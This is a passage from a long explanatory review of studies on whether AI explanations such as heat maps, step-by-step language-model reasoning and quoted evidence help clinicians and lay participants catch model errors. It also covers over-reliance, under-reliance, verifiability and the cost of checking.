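Accuracy rose 6 points from the first row to the last, but 5.2 of those points came from the prediction, so comparing only those two rows would overstate the benefit of the explanation. The saliency map added 0.8 points, or about seven more correct readings out of 875, which was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons also saw the maps last, so some of those seven may be due to practice. When the maps prompted them to change their minds, 31% of the changes were wrong.

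Two other experiments in the review had similar results. Adding coloured saliency maps to AI predictions did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedic doctors. In the other experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. People had designed those explanations by hand, so a poor explanation algorithm can't account for the result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heat maps. They also often followed the AI when it was wrong.

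### Skin lesions

Dermatology provides one of the better results for explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists judged 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. The explanations used features that dermatologists look for. Adding these explanations to the AI's answer raised balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles) by 2.8 percentage points compared with the answer alone. The gain was statistically significant and can be attributed to the explanations, but it amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. An earlier study of this approach, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations significantly raised dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses.

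Xuhai Xu and colleagues (2025) had a less favourable result in a larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which tested several kinds of explanation with 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), physicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction and its confidence, without similar images, a heat map or a written explanation.

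The abstract of the 2025 preprint gives a more favorable account of explanations. It describes experienced physicians as benefiting from AI with written explanations whether or not the AI was right. Both accounts can be true, because physicians may do better with an explained prediction than without AI, and better still with the prediction alone.

Every kind of explanation made the lay people more accurate, but largely because they deferred to a fairly accurate AI. Written explanations from a language model made them more confident even when the model was wrong. They often found vague rationales more convincing than specific ones, and they were easier to mislead than physicians.

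### Differences between clinicians

Explanations can help some doctors and harm others, and an average can hide this. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. They judged 65 images first without the model, then with its estimates, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations matched parts of each image to parts of the model's training images, so a clinician could see that a fetus looked like others of a certain age.

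The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimates and 14.3 days with explanations. The last improvement, of 1.4 days, has a margin of error of about 3 days either way. But the individual changes ranged widely:

| Clinician | Change in average error when explanations were added, in days |
|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 |
| 1 | −7.1 |
| 2 | −5.9 |
| 3 | −2.8 |
| 4 | −1.1 |
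| 5 | −0.2 |
| 6 | +0.4 |
| 7 | +1.2 |
| 8 | +4.4 |
| 9 | +4.6 |

Clinician 0 said that seeing where the model was looking improved their trust and understanding, and their agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%. Clinician 8 wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates. Clinician 6 needed proof that the algorithm was accurate, but no explanation.

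Some of this spread must be due to chance, since each clinician judged only 65 images per stage. The explanations always came last, so practice may have helped some clinicians and boredom hurt others. Researchers would have to test the same clinicians again on new images to find out whether explanations reliably help clinician 0 and harm clinician 9.

Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who later said the explanations were helpful tended to improve more. The intensive-care doctors' ratings, by contrast, had no connection with how closely they followed the AI. If the pattern holds, a hospital could let staff try the explanations and turn them off if they don't find them useful. However, the task was unusual, because sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring it and aren't trained to judge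 it by eye.

The explanations did not significantly change trust. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, while the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose from 3.33 to 3.39.

### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: an answer with little or no reasoning, a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each), or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

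| What radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with working alone, in points | AI's own accuracy | How often they followed a wrong AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | +5.0 | 75% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | +2.5 | 65% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 | 80% | 30% |

(For the differential diagnosis, the last two columns refer to the first diagnosis on the list. The ranges in the last column reflect whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong.)

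Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its answer, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists tell whether the AI was right.

The AI's accuracy also differed between the formats, which weakens that conclusion. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer, and here the model got 16 of 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with the plain format. The extra right answer could raise a radiologist's score by as much as 5 points if they would otherwise have missed the diagnosis, so it could account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

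Spitzer and colleagues tried to address this in two ways. They first looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists diagnosed 94.0% of these cases correctly with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the plain answer and 95.8% with the differential diagnosis, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. This comparison is fair but leaves out many cases, including some where the AI's help may have mattered most. The researchers also analysed all the cases, adjusting statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain answer.

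Written reasoning didn't appear to help radiologists catch mistakes. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and about as often with the plain answer. When the diagnosis was right, it also made little difference whether the reasoning was correct. They followed 90.8% of right diagnoses that came with correct reasoning and 94.0% of those that came with incorrect reasoning. If they had been checking the reasoning carefully, the second figure should have been lower.

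The differential diagnosis did worst on this measure, although doctors learn to make such lists to keep an open mind. The first diagnosis on the AI's list was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the second was right. Radiologists still usually chose the wrong first diagnosis.

A better test would have the model reason step by step for all the radiologists, but show the reasoning to only some of them and give the others just the final diagnosis. If seeing the reasoning made no difference, a hospital could keep the more accurate answers without having its radiologists read about 130 extra words per case.

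### Explanations that are wrong on purpose

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested faulty explanations on doctors, using a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. Eight clinicians, four junior and four more senior, chose doses for 40 cases in three rounds at least a week apart. They worked first without AI, then with the AI's dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. A panel of three specialists set the reference dose for each case.

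| What clinicians saw | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI's dose and an explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The clinicians were significantly more accurate when they saw the dose with an explanation than when they worked alone, but not significantly more accurate than when they saw the dose without one. Most of the improvement came from the junior clinicians. The senior clinicians also became more confident, although their accuracy hardly changed.

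In ten cases, without warning the clinicians, the researchers kept the AI's dose but shuffled the explanation so that it gave the wrong weight to each fact about the patient. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. The content of an explanation can therefore matter to doctors, whereas the fraud analysts' losses were about the same with random explanations as with real ones. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who sensibly became less confident after noticing that the explanation was nonsense would have lowered the score.

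He and colleagues adjusted the genuine explanations until a panel of specialists agreed that they fitted medical knowledge, but did not change the model that chose the doses. In one example, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had then risen. The original explanation counted this as a reason for a lower dose. The specialists considered that wrong, so the adjusted explanation counts it as a reason for a higher one. If the original explanation was faithful to the model, the adjustment hid a fault in the model from the doctors who use it. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used the system since December 2022.

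### Good advice that doctors reject

In October 2026, Yesil reported in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* on a trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which doctors did more damage by rejecting correct AI advice than by following wrong advice. Much of the worry about medical AI concerns the second mistake. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had released an earlier version of the trial paper as *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*.

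Fifty radiologists and 75 novices, who were other doctors and medical trainees, looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with both the prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting the AI's correct advice than by accepting its wrong advice, and they tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain.

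The AI's accuracy partly explains this. For example, a doctor reviewing 50 scans might get 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones. If she rejects 15% of the correct ones and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, she makes six mistakes by under-relying on the AI and four by over-relying on it. She is much more likely to accept a wrong prediction than to reject a correct one, but under-reliance still causes more of her mistakes because she sees four times as many correct predictions as wrong ones. That ratio will grow as models improve.

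Gaube and colleagues found that annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. Doctors can only under-rely on advice they have been given, so the under-reliance finding must compare annotated predictions with plain ones. It is therefore evidence that the annotations themselves helped.

The most prominent number in Yesil's article is less informative about explanations because it includes the benefit of the prediction. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with annotated AI advice as with no advice, which would raise a doctor's accuracy from 80% to about 88%. The number also covers only cases where the advice was correct, and a hospital would need to know the result for all cases, including the fifth in which the AI was wrong. The annotations did not make participants significantly faster either, probably because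 checking them takes time.

Clinicians also under-relied on models in other studies. When those in the fetal age study had explanations, they under-relied on the model about twice as often as they over-relied on it. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so they would have done much better by copying its estimates. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 on its own outperformed every group of radiologists, and the physicians who used CORA rejected far more right answers than they accepted wrong ones. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites other controlled studies in which failing to use correct advice was the more common and more serious mistake. It adds that experts may be more prone to this mistake, while novices tend to over-rely because they are worse at spotting errors.

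Over-reliance can still do harm. Jabbour and colleagues' biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, and a hospital doesn't always know in advance whether its own model is more like that one or the brain-scan model. An explanation that persuades doctors to follow the AI more often would improve their decisions with the brain-scan model but worsen them with the biased one.

### Counting the positive results

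Reviews of the field report better results than these individual trials. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 24 of 33 assessments of trust found that explanations raised it. This fits the Spanish vignette study, where explainability affected trust far more than accuracy did. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement.

However, the 23 positive results don't all concern the effect of an explanation. The review accepted comparisons with either AI that gave no explanation or no AI at all. For example, it counts the neurosurgeon trial as a success, although nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction. Any study without a score-only arm could have the same problem.

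Only eight of the 51 studies had a low risk of bias. Going by the review's descriptions, two of those eight compared doctors' accuracy when they saw an explanation with their accuracy when they saw only the AI's answer.

| Participants | Score-only comparison of accuracy? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | Yes | Saliency maps added no significant accuracy |
| 28 clinicians reading breast images | Yes | More detailed explanations lowered accuracy |
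| 45 emergency physicians | No | AI with heat maps didn't change their diagnoses |
| 118 people who weren't experts | No | They preferred counterfactuals to heat maps |
| 97 clinicians in a survey | No | They gave heat maps high ratings |
| 46 clinicians in six hospitals | No | They found explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases |
| 31 clinical geneticists | No | They were satisfied with the explanations |
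| 27 eye doctors | No | They understood the output less well than they thought |

The review describes explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases, as more promising than heat maps. One study found that similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. But the best-designed study of examples tested 118 non-experts and measured their opinions, such as trust and satisfaction. The two studies that reported better decisions had 10 and 16 doctors.

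Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect patients from the AI's mistakes. Explanations helped in two, hurt in two, made no difference in one and had mixed effects in one. In one of the studies where explanations hurt, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even in cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review of 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or with how the AI communicates uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, these features made the AI easier to interpret or improved accuracy. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance, so at least seven studies must have found both benefits and drawbacks. Most comparisons in the 140 studies were between people with AI and people without it, rather than between AI with and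 without explanations.

Newer experiments still lack a comparison group that sees only the AI's score, without an explanation. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The doctors trusted the highlighted text most, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They chose the right diagnosis more than 95% of the time even with the less reliable version of the AI, so there was hardly any room for a difference.

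Only four of the 51 imaging studies took place in real or nearly real clinical settings. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heat maps while diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another reported significantly better diagnoses across three centres. None of the 51 studies followed doctors long enough to find out whether they get better at using explanations or start to ignore them.

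## When explanations help people catch a model's errors

In most of the medical trials, explanations did little to help doctors notice when the AI was wrong. Experiments with lay people are larger and easier to vary, and they offer some clues about why.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. An explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the AI would therefore have raised their accuracy. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%.

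Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered law school admission questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions.

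On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88%. On the other two tasks, people again did better with the AI than either did alone, and explanations again did not significantly improve accuracy.

Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the law questions, but about 5 points more accurate on the book reviews. Without help, most people could judge the book reviews that the AI got wrong, so they may have learned to ignore the AI. For the reviews, highlights chosen by a researcher worked no better than those chosen by the software.

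### What the wider evidence shows

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, enough to lift an average person above about 74% of those working alone. But they fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

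Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In an experiment with the same design on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, people are worst at catching errors on the tasks where they most need a model, much as in Ghani's dilemma.

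A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is more favorable to explanations. It uses AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, and the gains were larger in experiments with explanations (p = 0.002). However, those experiments also differed from the rest in many other ways. A gain over working alone may also only mean that people accepted more advice from a fairly accurate AI. In the 171 results that included the AI's performance alone, people with AI still did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the two did better alone.

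Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that most experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI goes wrong. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, and in only 10 were participants told the right answer after each case. People given explanations but no such feedback did worse with the AI than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by 0.31. People given both did better by 0.30, although plausible values range from −0.18 to 0.48.

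Feedback plausibly helps, because a person who sees the outcomes can learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But no study in the analysis varied only the feedback. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment received feedback, and they beat the AI just as well without explanations. Many experts, such as loan officers, also can't get quick feedback.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

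*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) accounts for the mixed results by arguing that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it makes checking the answer easier than working it out from scratch. Suppose an AI classifies a maze as solvable. Finding the route could take several minutes, but if the AI draws it, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

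A passage from a trusted source can work in the same way. If an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and quotes an encyclopedia that confirms it, the reader doesn't need to check further. Highlighted words in a film review don't show whether the AI has classified the review correctly. The AI might call a review positive and highlight praise for the special effects, even though the last line says the film was terrible.

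| Explanation | What a person can check | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Path through a maze | Whether it crosses a wall | If it does, whether another path exists |
| Quoted passage | Whether it states the answer | Whether the source is right |
| Highlighted words in a review | Whether those words are positive | Whether the rest of the review outweighs them |
| Feature weights for a loan | Whether the applicant has the debts | Whether debts should count for that much |

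Whether an explanation helps people catch errors depends on the task as well as the explanation's format. If the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route, a drawing of one route is not enough to check the model's answer, because the route to another exit might be shorter. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would help.

People can't catch some of a model's mistakes from the information available. Two loan applicants may have identical files, but one defaults and the other repays. The model gives both the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them, and the loan officer couldn't tell which from any explanation based on the files. She can only judge whether the model is generally more reliable than she is on applications like these.

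To support their account, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of these tasks, and in each of the five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened without explanations.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking. The list also isn't entirely reliable. One of its five successes is a trivia experiment. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the experiments where the AI would have done better alone.

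Explanations can also improve decisions without letting people check the answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, on judging the sentiment of text, explanations gave people little useful information they lacked, so it isn't surprising that the explanations hardly helped. In the other, on spotting deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions. People may have learned useful cues from them or followed the AI more often.

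The account fits some of the medical results. Annotations on head scans, which a radiologist can check by looking at the marked spot, helped more than most heat maps. But a check has to be conclusive to be useful. The citations that seemed to mislead physicians using CORA may have been relevant without settling the question.

Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. If a guideline clearly rules out a drug for a patient, the doctor can rely on it even if the model reached its answer some other way. That seems right, but a bank that wants to know whether its model penalises a neighbourhood still needs a faithful explanation.

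### When checking is worth the effort

People don't always check an answer, even when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. Its five studies tested this with 731 crowdworkers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

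The first study varied the size of the maze. On 10-by-10 and 25-by-25 grids, highlighted paths didn't significantly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On a 50-by-50 grid, where solving the maze without help took much more effort, the paths reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy.

The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which described the same route but were tedious to follow. People given the directions accepted more wrong suggestions than people shown the highlighted path, and did no better than people given no explanation. In the third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made mistakes obvious. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group had only 15 people.

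In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. In the fifth, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They would give up about 17 more credits out of 100 for help with a medium maze than with an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues give no formula, but the basic trade-off is easy to write down. Checking pays when

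p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches and corrects the mistake, L is the loss from a mistake, and c is the cost of checking. This leaves out the risk that a check will overturn good advice.

Suppose a fraud model misclassifies 10% of payments, a mistake costs $60, and an analyst's time costs $1 a minute. The analyst could investigate a payment from scratch, read a list of feature weights, or open a record the software has found, such as a message from the cardholder saying they are travelling.

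| Check | Cost | Chance of catching a mistake | Expected saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate from scratch | $6.00 | 90% | $5.40 | −$0.60 |
| Read the feature weights | $0.50 | 5% | $0.30 | −$0.20 |
| Open the record | $1.00 | 70% | $4.20 | $3.20 |

Only the record is worth checking. If a mistake cost $600, all three checks would save money, but a full investigation would save the most, so the analyst wouldn't need an explanation. If a mistake still cost $60 but the model were wrong only 2% of the time, even opening the record would cost more than it saved. A better model can therefore make it sensible to check less, which leaves more of its remaining mistakes undiscovered.

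The person who checks a model's decision may not be the one harmed by a mistake. A loan officer needs ten minutes to check a refusal carefully, and if she doesn't, it is the applicant who loses the loan. An officer with a daily quota might skip checks that would be well worth the time if she took the applicant's loss into account.

Checking was unusually easy in the maze studies because a wrong suggestion always came with a visible flaw. A list of feature weights for a wrong credit score may look just like the list for a correct one. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to such explanations or to high-stakes decisions.

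### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking, for example by having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), the designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that people accepted less of the AI's correct advice and performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

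If people also reject more correct advice, that can cancel out the benefit. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. If a commitment design lowers the share of wrong advice that people accept from 50% to 35%, they catch three more mistakes. If it also lowers the share of correct advice they accept from 90% to 86%, they lose about three correct answers.

The fraud analysts worked faster with the model's score, but they would probably lose some of that speed if they had to make a decision before seeing it.

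Committing to an answer first doesn't guarantee that people will study the explanation either. Spillner and colleagues had 283 online participants predict whether students would drop out of university, then see an AI's prediction and decide again. Most also saw an explanation, but in 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on it. When the researchers hid an instruction inside an explanation, 87% of participants missed it, although in that case the AI agreed with their first answer, so they had little reason to read on. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have got by copying the AI.

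The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a more radical change, called evaluative AI. The system gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one. For a breathless patient, it might list fever as evidence for pneumonia and swollen legs as evidence for heart failure, and leave the doctor to weigh them. She can't copy a recommendation because there isn't one, but she has more to read and may do worse than the model alone. The choice of evidence can also mislead her.

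Much of the case for evaluative AI is still theoretical. Bansal and colleagues tested a similar idea by highlighting evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first. When the AI was unsure, people who saw both sides agreed with it less often than people who saw only the case for its answer. But they were no more accurate overall, and fewer of them found the explanations useful. This wasn't a full test of evaluative AI, because the AI still recommended an answer.

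### Three newer studies

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with the evidence behind them. They gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each, with an AI system's verdict on each claim and its level of certainty. Some workers also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Everyone could open the two documents the system had based its verdict on. The workers then chose to use the verdict or do more research.

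Participants named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they had an explanation. Those with explanations used the documents less, but turned to them when an explanation seemed inadequate. This fits Fok and Weld's account, since people can use a document to find out that a claim is false, but mostly have to take an explanation on trust. The more people trusted the system, the more they tended to use its explanations rather than the evidence.

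However, all the participants had access to the documents, so we can't tell from the study how much the documents improved decisions. The documents were also a click away on the same screen, whereas in another experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time.

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and an AI system's scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw explanations of the scores. Participants' ratings differed more from the inaccurate scores than from the accurate ones, so they noticed something was wrong. But participants who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't, while explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate.

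The explanations seem to have made the low scores more convincing, although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected them to make errors more noticeable by pointing people to the relevant parts of a CV. No part of a CV proves that an applicant deserves a particular score, so participants could only judge whether the reasons sounded sensible.

Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested text, pictures and a combination of the two as explanations for software that predicts where crime will occur. The participants were 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 crowdworkers. The combination raised the officers' trust but didn't improve their decisions. No kind of explanation led either group to trust the system appropriately, and participants often favoured whatever confirmed their existing views.

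An officer can't check a forecast of tomorrow's crime by reading the reasons for it. Later crime records may not help much either. If the forecast leads to more patrols in one neighbourhood, officers will probably record more crime there, and the forecast will look right even if crime is no more common there than elsewhere.

### Which results need a trial with experts

The 12 retired officers were the only participants in these experiments who were clearly experts in the task. Hunsicker and colleagues looked for people interested in recruitment but didn't require expertise.

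| Study | Participants | What a trial with experts should test |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Whether explanations make experts accept more wrong advice |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Whether experts catch more errors when checking is cheap |
| Spillner and colleagues | Online participants | Whether experts read explanations after committing to an answer |
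| Warren and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Whether access to evidence improves fact-checkers' decisions |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | People interested in recruitment | Whether recruiters also give inaccurate scores more weight |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 12 retired officers and 180 crowdworkers | Whether the result holds with more officers |

The medical trials have partly answered the first question, with mixed results. The second is probably the most important, because experts differ from crowdworkers on both sides of the trade-off. A doctor can check some answers that a lay person can't, and a mistake matters more to her. But her time is also worth more, and she may have seen the model be right hundreds of times.

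A bank could test which kind of explanation helps its fraud analysts catch more of a model's errors. Analysts would see the model's advice on every payment. For some payments they would also see a list of feature weights, and for others a record that might settle the case, such as a message from the cardholder. Some records should contradict the model when it is wrong, and others should look relevant but be inconclusive. The bank could then measure whether analysts catch more errors with the records than with the feature weights, how often inconclusive records mislead them, and whether the savings cover the cost of the extra time.
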